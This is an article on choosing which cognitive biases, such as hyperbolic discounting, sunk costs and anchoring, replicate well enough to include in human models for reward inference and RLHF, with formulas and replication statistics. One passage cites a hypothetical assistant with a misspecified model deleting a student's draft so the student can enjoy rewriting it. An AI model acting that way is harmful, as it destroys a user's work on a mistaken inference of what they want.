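# Choosing which cognitive biases are robust enough to build into models of human behavior

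## What does it mean to build a bias into a model of a person?

Building a bias into a model of a person means including a formula for it in the model's assumptions about how preferences lead to behavior. A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of rationality, and psychologists have cataloged about two hundred of them. Biases matter for reward inference, which is the estimation of what a person wants from what the person does. A system that recommends articles, drafts replies or plans a trip needs such an estimate, and it must rely mostly on people's choices, actions and ratings because few people can write out their preferences in full. If the system's designers ignore a bias, the system will mistake the bias's effects for preferences. For example, it will infer that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants cigarettes.

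*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) treats behavior as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each outcome a number representing how much the person wants it. The planner takes a reward function and a situation and returns behavior, including mistakes. The human model consists of the planner and any other assumptions about how wants lead to actions.

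Inference runs this machinery backward. Researchers start with a range of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each. For every candidate they use the planner to compute how likely the observed actions would be if that candidate were true, and they shift probability toward the candidates that make the actions likely:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

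Here $R$ is the candidate reward function, $a_i$ is the action the person took in situation $s_i$, and the planner supplies the last factor. When the evidence is observed actions, the procedure is called inverse reinforcement learning. Nobody observes the reward function directly, so there is no simple way to check from the data whether the planner was right.

### Noisy rationality and its limits

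The standard planner is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It has people choose better options more often, with random error. For a choice between two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the formula is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the better option. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, the person picks A about 73% of the time with β = 1, about 95% with β = 3, and 50% with β = 0. Conversely, if a person picks A in 73 of 100 trials, we can infer that β times the reward gap is about 1.

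Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of two answers, usually uses this formula to turn the comparisons into rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically fix β at one value for everybody, which amounts to assuming that all human error is uniform random noise.

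For some tasks that is a fair assumption. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Owain Evans and three co-authors, gives throwing a ball and locating a distant sound as examples. The assumption fails when errors consistently lean one way. In a choice between two options, the formula gives the better option more than half of the choices for any positive β. Extra noise moves that share closer to one half but never below it. Under this model, the option a person chooses more often is therefore always the one they prefer, so no positive β can describe someone who usually picks the option they want less.

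*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulates an agent that walks through a grid of streets to find lunch. On two of three occasions it ends up at a donut store, and on the third it takes a long detour around the donut store to reach a vegetarian cafe. A model that allows only for random noise yields a preference for donuts and treats the detour as an accident. A model that also allows for temptation puts the probability that the agent prefers the cafe at 0.59. Of 50 human subjects who saw the same three walks, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. Both figures are only slightly above one half, which seems about right for three lunches, but the noise-only model discards the evidence that the detour provides about the agent's preferences.

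Random noise also doesn't favor errors in one direction. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take (the planning fallacy), and anyone who knows this can guess that the student wanted to finish earlier. Under noisy rationality, it is just as possible that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

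One could lower β whenever a bias seems likely. Horter and colleagues do this with a language model that judges, for each comparison, whether the chosen answer reflects a bias. Giving suspect choices less weight limits how much they mislead the model. But to learn from a biased choice what the person wanted, a designer has to put the bias itself into the planner.

### Alice and the nine days

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans work through an example with and without the bias. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and each day she either works or waits. If she works, she finishes the task and receives an unknown reward R, minus 1 unit for doing the work and a tiny penalty for each day of delay. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth. The problem is to infer from this how much she cares about the task.

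The bias is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steep the discount is. The curve drops sharply at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as time passes. With k = 1, $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 a day later, which feels like $55, so the person takes the $100. Exponential discounting takes off the same fraction every day, so the ratio between the two discounted values stays constant and the preference never reverses.

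Steinhardt and Evans compare two models of a person, Alice. Their "Optimal" model assumes that she chooses optimally, apart from an unknown amount of random noise. Their "Possibly Discounting" model includes that possibility but also allows her to be a hyperbolic discounter with an unknown discount rate k.

Under the Optimal model, an error-free Alice who values the finished task at more than its cost does it on day one, since delay brings only a penalty. An error-prone Alice with the same values might wait, but waiting is the worse option, so its probability on any day is at most one half, and the probability of six waits in a row is at most 1 in 64. If Alice does not care about the task, six waits are what one would expect. So after six days, it is nearly certain under this model that R is less than the cost of the work. In the textbook's version of the problem, with two days left, the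 probability that Alice will work at the last minute is 0.005 under the Optimal model and about 0.2 under the Possibly Discounting model.

Then Alice does the work. An Alice who is indifferent to the task and makes few errors would almost never do that, so the only explanation left is that her choices are extremely noisy. Choices that are mostly noise carry almost no information about her wishes, so the estimate of R goes back to roughly where it stood before day one, even though the data cover nine days and include the day she finished the paper. The model also predicts that she will probably start her next task early, because someone who flips a coin each morning will have started by day three about seven times in eight, but the real Alice will probably leave it to the last day again.

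Under the Possibly Discounting model the estimate never settles on indifference, and when Alice works on the last day the inferred reward rises while the inferred noise hardly moves. The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose that the reward arrives one day after the work, that the penalty for delay is negligible, and that Alice is what economists call naive, meaning that each day she expects tomorrow's Alice to stick to today's plan. On the final day she works only if the discounted reward R/(1 + k) exceeds the cost of 1, so R must be above 1 + k. On every earlier day she waits only if working tomorrow looks better than working today:

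$$-\frac{1}{1+k} + \frac{R}{1+2k} > -1 + \frac{R}{1+k}$$

which simplifies to R < 1 + 2k. An Alice who puts the task off to the last day and then does it therefore has a reward between 1 + k and 1 + 2k. With k = 1 that is between 2 and 3, or two to three times the cost of the work. With k = 0 the range is empty: no unbiased, error-free person behaves like this.

By the same inequality, an Alice with k = 1 and R = 2.5 behaves exactly like an Alice with k = 2 and R = 4, so nine days of observation are not enough to distinguish them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this problem is general. For hyperbolic discounters, observed behavior usually does not determine the reward function precisely enough to identify the best course of action under it.

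### The designer's problem

The Optimal model fails on Alice because it is misspecified, meaning that the process that produced her behavior is not among those the model allows. No combination of R and noise describes a person who wants the task done and reliably puts it off. Every standard model is misspecified for real people. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the most common human models, including noisy rationality, are all far simpler than the actual relation between human preferences and behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects more specifically that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action without error before choosing noisily among them, which people with limited time and attention can't do.

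Adding biases freely is risky because a bias that is real in general can be the wrong one for a particular case. Suppose the designers of the graduate student's assistant have built in hyperbolic discounting and left out the planning fallacy. The model then has to explain the late nights before the deadline in terms of short-term reward, and it may infer that the student enjoys late nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine the resulting assistant deleting the draft so that the student can have the pleasure of writing it again.

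So the designer has a catalog of some two hundred biases and must decide which of them get a formula. Taking them all is hardly an option, since every addition costs computation and opens new ways to explain the same behavior. Shah and colleagues think it hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is displaying, and they may well be right. But plain noisy rationality is a choice too. It sets every bias to zero. Five tests help to sort the candidates:

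1. The effect replicates.
2. Its size is known.
3. It can be measured in the person being modeled.
4. It holds in the setting where the model will be used.
5. It can be written as a formula whose omission would change the inferred reward.

Replication matters because modeling an error that people do not make can produce wrong estimates of what they value. Suppose a designer fixes k at 1 for a person who has no such bias. If the person does the task on day one, the model implies that the task is worth more than 3 to them, because a discounter would need that much to start at once. Without the bias, any value above 1 would be enough. Estimating k from the data, with zero allowed, reduces the problem, but only where the data can distinguish a small k from a large one.

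The size of a bias matters for much the same reason. If all we know about Alice is that she discounts hyperbolically, with k anywhere from 0.5 to 4, her reward for the task could be anything from 1.5 to 9. Knowing that a bias exists and its direction is not much use if the correction could be slight or sixfold.

Even a well-established average may not fit Alice. Ideally the system would estimate her own k, and this can work in favorable conditions. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) wrote memory decay as a formula and recovered the correct memory limits of simulated users from fewer than 100 steps of a navigation task. Unlike real people, however, those users were built to obey the formula. The system may also need to estimate more than k. In the lunch example, a naive agent and a "sophisticated" one, who foresees the temptation, can have the same discount curve but take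 different routes. The naive agent walks past the donut store and gives in, while the sophisticated one goes around.

A bias measured in one setting may not carry over to another. Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from questions about sums of money, but Alice is writing a paper. Shah and colleagues expect people to plan in the same way across variations of one task but to have different biases in different tasks. The cause of a bias also matters. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that perfectly patient people who can foresee the future only through noisy mental simulation will act as if they discounted it, under some conditions along a hyperbolic curve. A clearer forecast might stop Alice's delays if noisy simulation causes them, but not if she is truly impatient. A formula fitted in one setting would describe her behavior there equally well under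 either cause, but under one of them it could make wrong predictions in another setting.

Requiring a formula rules out more biases than one might expect. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the word "bias" covers objects of different mathematical types, so they cannot all be built into the same part of a planner. When Shah and colleagues wanted to simulate people who misjudge probabilities, they considered the availability heuristic, the tendency to rate events as likelier when they come easily to mind. It depended too much on context to apply to their navigation task in any obvious way, so they settled for agents who were overconfident or underconfident about where their next step would take them.

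A bias can have a good formula and still not affect the inferred reward, in which case the model can leave it out. In the two-option equation, only the difference r(A) − r(B) matters, so a bias that inflates both options by the same amount cancels out, and one that multiplies all differences by a common factor is absorbed into β. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to which other biases can be left out. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that wrongly assumes the person enjoys boring jobs still predicts their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

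## How many catalogued biases survive replication?

Somewhat more than half of catalogued biases survive replication, if the classic experiments that researchers have repeated are a fair sample of the catalogs. In a replication, researchers test the same claim on new data, usually from new people. They commonly count it as successful if they find an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. However, the large projects chose their studies from journals or picked famous experiments. None of them set out to work through a catalog of biases, which would be awkward because many entries are not claims that an experiment could confirm or refute.

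### What the catalogs contain

The best-known catalog is a list in an online encyclopedia that anyone can edit. It has about 245 entries, counted by heading, slightly more than the usual figure of two hundred. The "cognitive bias codex", a wheel-shaped chart that circulates widely online, rearranges entries from an earlier version of the list and adds no evidence. In 2020, Evanthia Dimara and colleagues published a taxonomy for people who design data visualizations. It sorts biases by the task a person is doing, and the encyclopedia's editors have since adopted a version of it. They list 47 entries under decisions, 41 under estimates, and 61, the largest group, under memory. The rest concern judging hypotheses, explaining events and reporting opinions.

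Most models of human behavior describe choices, so the 47 decision entries are the natural place to look. Entries elsewhere can matter too, since someone who misremembers a restaurant or underestimates how long a task will take will act on the mistaken belief. But a fair number of them have no obvious place in a planner. Selection bias and Berkson's paradox are problems in data analysis, groupthink occurs in groups rather than individuals, and childhood amnesia, the lack of memories from before about age four, isn't really an error of judgment.

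Some biases are also listed more than once. Illusory correlation (seeing a relationship between unrelated events) and the subadditivity effect (judging a whole to be less likely than the sum of its parts) each appear twice. Present bias has its own entry, although it is also given as another name for hyperbolic discounting. Such repeats can distort a model. Suppose a designer models Alice, who put off her paper until the ninth day, with one formula for present bias and another for hyperbolic discounting, each at its full published strength. The model would discount her reward twice and therefore overestimate how much the paper is worth to her. Fitting both strengths to her behavior would avoid the double correction, but an increase in one could then offset a decrease in the other.

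Many entries name a pattern of behavior but not its cause. *Revisiting the status quo bias*, by Xiao, Piara and colleagues, describes that bias as a general preference for sticking with a previously chosen option. Someone who has kept the same health plan for ten years fits the description. They may weigh the losses from switching more heavily than the gains, they may never have got around to comparing plans, or they may like the one they have. A designer would need to weight losses more heavily in the first case, account for the effort of comparing plans in the second, and include no bias in the third. The inferred value of the plan would be different in each case.

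Other entries are opposites. After five heads in a row, a person who commits the gambler's fallacy expects tails, while a person who commits the hot-hand fallacy expects a streak to continue. One formula can cover both. For short streaks, let the person's probability of another head after n heads be

$$P(\text{heads}) = 0.5 + \delta n$$

where a negative δ gives the gambler's fallacy and a positive δ gives the hot hand. With enough data on one person, a system could estimate δ. Without such data the catalog is no help, because it supports either sign. Optimism bias and pessimism bias raise the same difficulty. The worse-than-average effect, the belief that one is worse than other people at something, is easier to handle because it comes with a condition: it applies to difficult tasks. Even there, a designer would have to decide how difficult a task must be and how far the person's estimate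 moves.

Most entries don't define a bias precisely enough to model. The halo effect, for example, is the tendency of one good or bad trait to influence judgments of a person's other traits. To build that into a planner, a designer needs to know which traits affect judgments of which others, and by how much. Hyperbolic discounting is unusually convenient because it comes with a formula.

### The replication record

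Gilad Feldman, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, coordinates a group in which students repeat well-known experiments. Its results come closest to showing what share of biases survive replication. In *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (2019), Feldman counted 39 completed replications, of which 23 were successful, 3 semi-successful, 6 inconclusive and 7 likely unsuccessful. The success rate was 59%, or 67% including the semi-successful replications.

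Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, report on 28 replications that the group began in 2019 and 2020. These covered social psychology as well as judgment research, and the median original paper had 1,039 citations. The replicators registered their plans in advance, recruited American or British participants online, and aimed for samples with at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Sixteen of the 28 effects (57%) replicated. With so few studies, the rate for classics of this kind could plausibly be from about 40% to 73%. Feldman also chose the studies largely for their influence, so they are not a random sample of either field.

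A replication rate that pools judgment biases with social psychology effects probably understates how well the judgment biases replicate. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), the first "Many Labs" project, tested 13 effects on 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Ten replicated consistently. Evidence was weak for an eleventh, that imagining contact with another group reduces prejudice. The two clear failures were the claims that a glimpse of a flag makes people more conservative and that a glimpse of money makes them more supportive of the existing social system. All three come from social psychology. The judgment tasks, which Klein and colleagues list in a separate paper on the data, all replicated consistently, including anchoring, sunk costs, gain-loss framing and a backward-looking version of the gambler's fallacy.

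In the sunk-cost task, participants imagine holding a ticket to a football game on a freezing day, and they say they are more likely to go if they paid for the ticket than if it was free. A model that inferred preferences from the paying fans' behavior without accounting for sunk costs would overestimate how much they enjoy football in the cold. In the framing task, people choose between a safe and a risky program to fight a deadly disease. They are more willing to gamble when the same outcomes are described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. In the gambling task, people who hear that someone rolled an unlikely combination of dice guess that the person had been rolling for longer than do people who hear about a more likely combination.

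These are good candidates, but the evidence weakens as the claims become more specific. Petrov and colleagues, who repeated a 2001 study of sunk costs, describe the earlier findings as largely consistent when the sunk cost is money. Findings for time have varied more, which is a problem for modeling someone like Alice, whose main investment in a paper is time.

Replication databases show a similar pattern. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT) is a network that keeps several of them. Its volunteers compiled *Replications & Reversals*, which grew to more than 600 effects from 22 disciplines, but the organizers warn that nobody has checked all the entries. They refer readers who need validated data to two successors, the FORRT Replication Database and the FORRT Library of Replication Attempts. For the flag study, *Replications & Reversals* gives an original effect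 of 0.50 standard deviations and an average of 0.03 in the Many Labs replications.

FORRT's *Judgment and Decision Making* lists 17 studies first published in one specialist journal, most of them replications themselves. Only five have replication attempts on record. The backward-looking gambler's fallacy replicated. Two studies had mixed results, including one on how regret and accountability affect the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior third option changes the choice between the first two. The two claims that failed to replicate were that people who find it hard to move on from setbacks or act on their plans respond differently to sunk costs, and that people with better working memory are more biased in risky choices.

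Both failures concern claims about who shows the sunk-cost or framing effect more strongly, so they don't count against the effects themselves. A designer would need such claims to adjust a bias to a particular person without measuring it directly. Two failures are too few to generalize from, but replicating a bias does not confirm its published moderators (the conditions or traits said to strengthen or weaken it).

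Outside judgment research, the record is somewhat worse. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Some papers contributed several claims, and when each paper counts once, the rate is 49%, both overall and for psychology alone. For 24 claims, almost 9%, the effect was significant in the opposite direction. In a model of human behavior, a reversed effect would be worse than a null result, because a bias with the wrong sign pushes the inferred reward away from the truth.

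### Can experts tell in advance?

Before the results of their 28 studies came in, Chandrashekar and colleagues tested whether specialists could reliably pick out the sound findings, which would let a designer ask them and skip the replications. The researchers gave each participant $50 to trade contracts that paid out if a given study replicated, so a contract's price served as the group's estimate of the probability. The average final price implied a replication rate of 70%, and a survey of the same people gave an estimate of 65%. The actual rate was 57%.

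The markets gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% for 18 of the 28 studies. Predicting success every time would have been right for 16. Studies with higher prices were more likely to replicate, but price was a weak guide (a correlation of 0.43). *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four earlier forecasting projects and found that the markets were right 73% of the time, though still too optimistic overall.

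A quicker screen, checking the original p-value, did rather well in the same pooled data. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that original results with p-values below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for significant results above that threshold. Because a designer can look up a p-value in minutes, this would be a sensible first filter for the many catalog entries that nobody has tried to replicate.

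### Why published effects are too large

Effects are usually smaller in replications than in the original studies, even when the replication confirms them. In Tyner and colleagues' project, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, this is equivalent to the difference between their means falling from about half a standard deviation to about a fifth.

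Much of the explanation is publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. Suppose a bias really shifts people's judgments by 0.2 standard deviations and many labs test it, each with 50 people per group. Sampling error typically moves a lab's estimate up or down by about 0.2, and only estimates above roughly 0.4 are statistically significant. About one lab in six will get such a result by luck. If journals publish only those results, the average published effect will be 0.5, two and a half times the real one, even if every lab analyzed its data honestly. Questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the best, inflate published effects further.

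The filter for significant results is strong. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues collected all the outcomes they could identify and estimated that 90% were significant. They point out that some shrinkage was inevitable because they selected only positive results for replication, and results chosen for being high tend to come out lower the second time.

The shrinkage in their data closely matches the invented example, but it doesn't show that all the original effects were real and small. According to the research blog Replication Index, a replication rate of 50% could arise in two ways. Most of the effects might be real but smaller than first reported, so that many replications miss them. Or half might not exist, while the other half are solid. In the first case, a designer should include most biases with small corrections. In the second, the designer should make no correction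 for half of the biases and correct for the rest at close to full strength. A designer can't tell from the average rate which case applies to a given bias, so each candidate needs its own replication record, with effect sizes.

Successful replication gives good evidence of a bias's direction but much weaker evidence of its published size. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for successful replication to their results, and success rates ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from combining the original data with the new data, which carries any inflation in the original result into the combined estimate. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect size fell within the replication's margin of error. The lowest rate is the relevant one for a designer who plans to copy a parameter from the original paper into a model of human behavior.

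A little arithmetic shows how much damage an inflated parameter can do. Take the two-option formula for noisy rationality, with β = 1, and add a term b for a pull toward option A, perhaps because A is the default:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B) + b)}}$$

Suppose the true pull is 0.2 and the person picks A half the time. The exponent must then be zero, so A is worth 0.2 less to them than B. A model without the bias estimates that the options are worth the same, an error of 0.2. A model with an inflated pull of 0.5 estimates that A is worth 0.5 less, an error of 0.3. In this setup, correcting for more than twice the true pull is worse than not correcting at all, and the median shrinkage in the replications was more than twofold. So a designer who trusts a bias's direction should still take its size from large preregistered replications, or estimate it from the person's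 own behavior.

Even a precise replication estimate may apply only to the question tested. Data from thirty-six samples can show how strongly people respond to a story about a football ticket, but not how strongly they respond to sunk costs in general. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer make this criticism of the Many Labs project, though they praise the project and it successfully replicated their own gambling study. They want researchers to test several versions of the same scenario, which would give more realistic effect sizes and show how much those sizes vary.

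### Dated materials and changed populations

Defenders of a finding that fails to replicate often argue that the new study was not a fair test. The objection has some merit because no experiment can be repeated exactly. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it now could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim. Judgment studies that mention old prices or products raise the same problem, since keeping the original wording may confuse participants and updating it may change what the study tests.

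Replicators have checked whether flawed methods, small samples or changed populations explain failed replications. Tyner and colleagues used the original materials where they were available and relevant, had other researchers review each plan beforehand, and recorded every known departure from the original design. Their median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples explain few of the failures. Klein and colleagues compared laboratory with online participants and American with international samples. These differences mostly did not predict the size of an effect, and they mattered less than which effect was being tested. All the samples came from about the same time, though, so the comparison can't rule out a change over decades.

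The sharpest dispute concerned the Reproducibility Project, which repeated 100 psychology findings and succeeded with fewer than 40%. Critics blamed some of the failures on small samples and other flaws in the replications. Researchers in a later project, Many Labs 5, repeated ten of the failed studies. According to Replication Index, they used both the protocols that had failed and versions revised with the original authors. The Center for Open Science announced that the results suggest poor replication did not cause the earlier failures (*Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due…*, 2020).

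None of this proves that any particular original finding was false. Tyner and colleagues say that a single failed replication does not justify that conclusion, because the new study may have missed a real effect or differed from the original in some way nobody noticed. The designer of a human model mostly doesn't need to know why a replication failed. If a bias appeared in students in 1985 but does not appear in adults today, or appears only with the original wording, a model of people living now should leave it out or give it a parameter that can go to zero.

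## Is anchoring robust enough to build in?

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgment to shift toward a number the person considered earlier. It is robust enough to build in when people have just considered a number that could be relevant to their answer, such as a suggested price. When the number is visibly random or merely in view, the effect is usually weak or absent, and correcting for it can do harm. Anchoring matters for reward inference because people often express what they want in numbers, such as prices and ratings, shortly after seeing other numbers.

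### How the experiments work

In the standard experiment, people say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than some number, the anchor, and then give their own estimate. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) cites a 1995 study in which Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people about the length of the Mississippi River. The median estimate was 300 miles among people who first considered 70 miles, 1,500 among those who first considered 2,000, and 800 among those given no anchor.

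Participants might take anchors like these as hints, so some researchers make it obvious that the anchor is random. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

In an experiment on prices, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy products such as wine and a cordless keyboard for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. Then they asked for the most each student would pay. That answer could lead to a real purchase, because the experimenters drew a price at random and a student whose maximum was higher bought the product at the drawn price. Misstating their maximum could only get students a worse deal,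 so they had reason to be honest. Even so, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered two to three and a half times as much as the fifth with the lowest.

In the incidental version, the number is present when the person makes the judgment, perhaps in the name of a restaurant, but nobody asks them about it.

### The average effect

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten, combines 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. In those comparisons, the high-anchor group's answers were on average 0.825 standard deviations higher. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher answer than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias.

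However, the average combines results that differ for real reasons. About 94% of the variation among them reflects differences between studies rather than sampling error. Effects were smaller or absent when the number was incidental, came from a random source, or measured something else, such as a weight before a question about length. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on the Replication Index blog, reaches a similar conclusion about incidental numbers, as do David Shanks and colleagues in the new studies and meta-analysis it cites.

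Schley and Weingarten also found smaller effects in studies that offered incentives, such as payment for accuracy, but those studies may differ from others in many ways. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, includes a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that varied incentives and other conditions directly. Incentives made no clear difference, so a designer shouldn't assume that anchoring disappears when real money is at stake. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which also reports on an experiment of the same size, found that people were less anchored when the number was less informative about the answer and when they felt they knew more about the subject.

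Comparing high anchors with low ones also overstates the correction a designer needs, because a person usually faces only one anchor. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 29 studies of legal decisions, such as damages and prison terms. It found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, along with signs of publication bias.

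### From an effect size to a formula

A planner needs a rule that turns a true value and an anchor into an answer. The simplest is a weighted average:

$$\text{stated value} = (1-w)\cdot\text{true value} + w\cdot\text{anchor}$$

Here w is the weight on the anchor, from 0 (no anchoring) to 1 (repeating the anchor). If two groups have the same true values on average, their answers should differ by w times the gap between their anchors. For the Mississippi, the answers differed by 1,200 miles and the anchors by 1,930, so w was about 0.62. If the true value is the unanchored median of 800 miles, the formula predicts answers of about 346 and 1,546 miles, close to the actual 300 and 1,500.

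w cannot be calculated from the meta-analytic average alone, because the average measures the difference in units of standard deviation and doesn't account for how far apart the anchors were. If people's prices for a product have a standard deviation of $15, an effect of 0.825 is a difference of about $12.40. In that case, w is about 0.21 if the anchors were $60 apart and about 0.62 if they were $20 apart.

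Studies of prices often measure how much the stated price rises for each extra dollar in the anchor, which is the number a designer wants. In the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues, 116 students named prices for goods such as keyboards and chocolates. Some used their Social Security digits as the anchor, and others drew a card from a deck of 100. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised their average price by 19 cents. In a second experiment the increase was 23 cents, whether the researchers described the task as a class activity or as an experiment. In a third it was 26 cents, even though students drew a new anchor for every product and some first recalled what they had paid for similar things.

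Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, got a very different result. Each of their 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named their lowest selling price. Each extra euro in the anchor raised their lowest selling price by about two cents.

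| Judgment | Source of the anchor | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the Mississippi | Number in the question | 0.62 |
| African countries in the UN | Wheel of fortune | 0.36 |
| Buying prices for consumer goods (Yoon and colleagues) | Social Security digits or drawn cards | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Selling price for wine (Ioannidis and colleagues) | Die rolled by the participant | 0.02 |

The wine study's margin of error for w runs from −0.10 to 0.14, which rules out an anchoring effect as strong as those in the card experiments but not a w of 0.1.

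### How all of these results can be right

Ioannidis and colleagues think the difference depends on whether people take the anchor to be informative. They reviewed earlier experiments that tested anchoring on prices with real payments. Anchors that were informative, or that participants might have mistaken for informative, had a sizable effect, while transparently random ones had essentially none. They put Yoon and colleagues' card draws in the first group because the instructions did not rule out a connection between the cards and the products' real prices. In their view, anchoring on prices happens because people can be tricked into treating a useless number as relevant.

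This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. All the results with transparently random anchors come from two papers, their own and a 2012 study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis. In a 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson, about a third of participants said they considered their Social Security number informative, but they were not more anchored than the rest. In another experiment in the same paper, participants who considered the anchor informative were more anchored. The wheel of fortune result is also hard to explain on this account, because everyone could see the wheel spin. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack took the older view that anchoring occurs even when the number is clearly uninformative. Perceived relevance probably strengthens anchoring without being its only cause, and it may matter more for prices than for facts people barely know.

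*Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than early studies had reported. The effect was weaker in selling tasks and stronger with non-random anchors. The wine study used a selling task and a random anchor, so its near-zero result is roughly in line with this analysis.

The range of the anchors also matters. In the first experiment by Yoon and colleagues, $25 for the chocolates was already more than 91% of students would pay, and $75 was more than 99% would pay, and the anchor had little effect. For the keyboard, the same two prices were at the 24th and 91st percentiles of what students would pay, and the effect was clear. The 2012 study had the narrowest percentile gaps between anchors, which may explain part of its null result.

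Real payments show the same pattern. Jung, Perfecto and Nelson (2016), in *Anchoring in Payment*, reported 16 field studies with almost 22,000 people in which customers could pay what they wanted. Anchoring appeared mainly when the anchors were far apart in the distribution of what people actually paid. When the same choice was hypothetical, anchoring was as large and reliable as the laboratory literature suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues found that the field comparisons they included from this paper had an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations, about a sixth of the average in the large meta-analysis. Li and colleagues, however, found larger effects outside the laboratory than in it.

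A large average effect, a moderate effect on prices and a null result for a rolled die are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of anchoring. No single value of w fits them all.

### What the formula leaves out

The weighted average gives implausible predictions for extreme anchors. With w = 0.1, it predicts that someone who values a mug at $20 and has just considered a price of $10,000 would offer $1,018. The oldest theory of anchoring, the adjustment theory, avoids this problem. In that theory, people start at the anchor and move away from it until they reach an answer that seems plausible. A person who finds anything up to $25 plausible would stop at $25, whether they started from $50 or from $10,000. A designer could therefore cap the anchor at the edge of the plausible range. The cap shouldn't be too tight, because *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found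 larger effects for more extreme anchors.

There is some evidence against the rest of the adjustment theory. If people stop adjusting too early, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four studies with 898 people, and found no such effect. This evidence gives a planner no reason to raise w for hurried answers. However, the formula may need different weights for low and high anchors, because low anchors influenced payments more than high ones in the field studies by Jung and colleagues.

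Two other theories differ on what an anchor changes. According to the selective accessibility theory, considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone who wonders whether a car costs 40,000 marks thinks of Mercedes and BMW, and those thoughts affect their estimate. According to the scale distortion theory, the anchor changes only how the person uses the number scale, not their view of the car, much as $30 seems small to someone who has just thought about $1,000.

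The difference matters considerably for reward inference. If an anchor changes only the number a person reports, the model needs a correction only where it turns wants into ratings, not in the person's other choices. If the anchor changes what the person thinks of the product, it may also affect whether they buy it. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on one scale before estimating anything. If anchors worked by distorting the scale, each new anchor should have overridden the distortion from the one before, but the estimates still followed each object's own anchor. This is evidence against scale distortion as the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish selective accessibility, which fits the results of the 1,968-person experiment less well than adjustment does.

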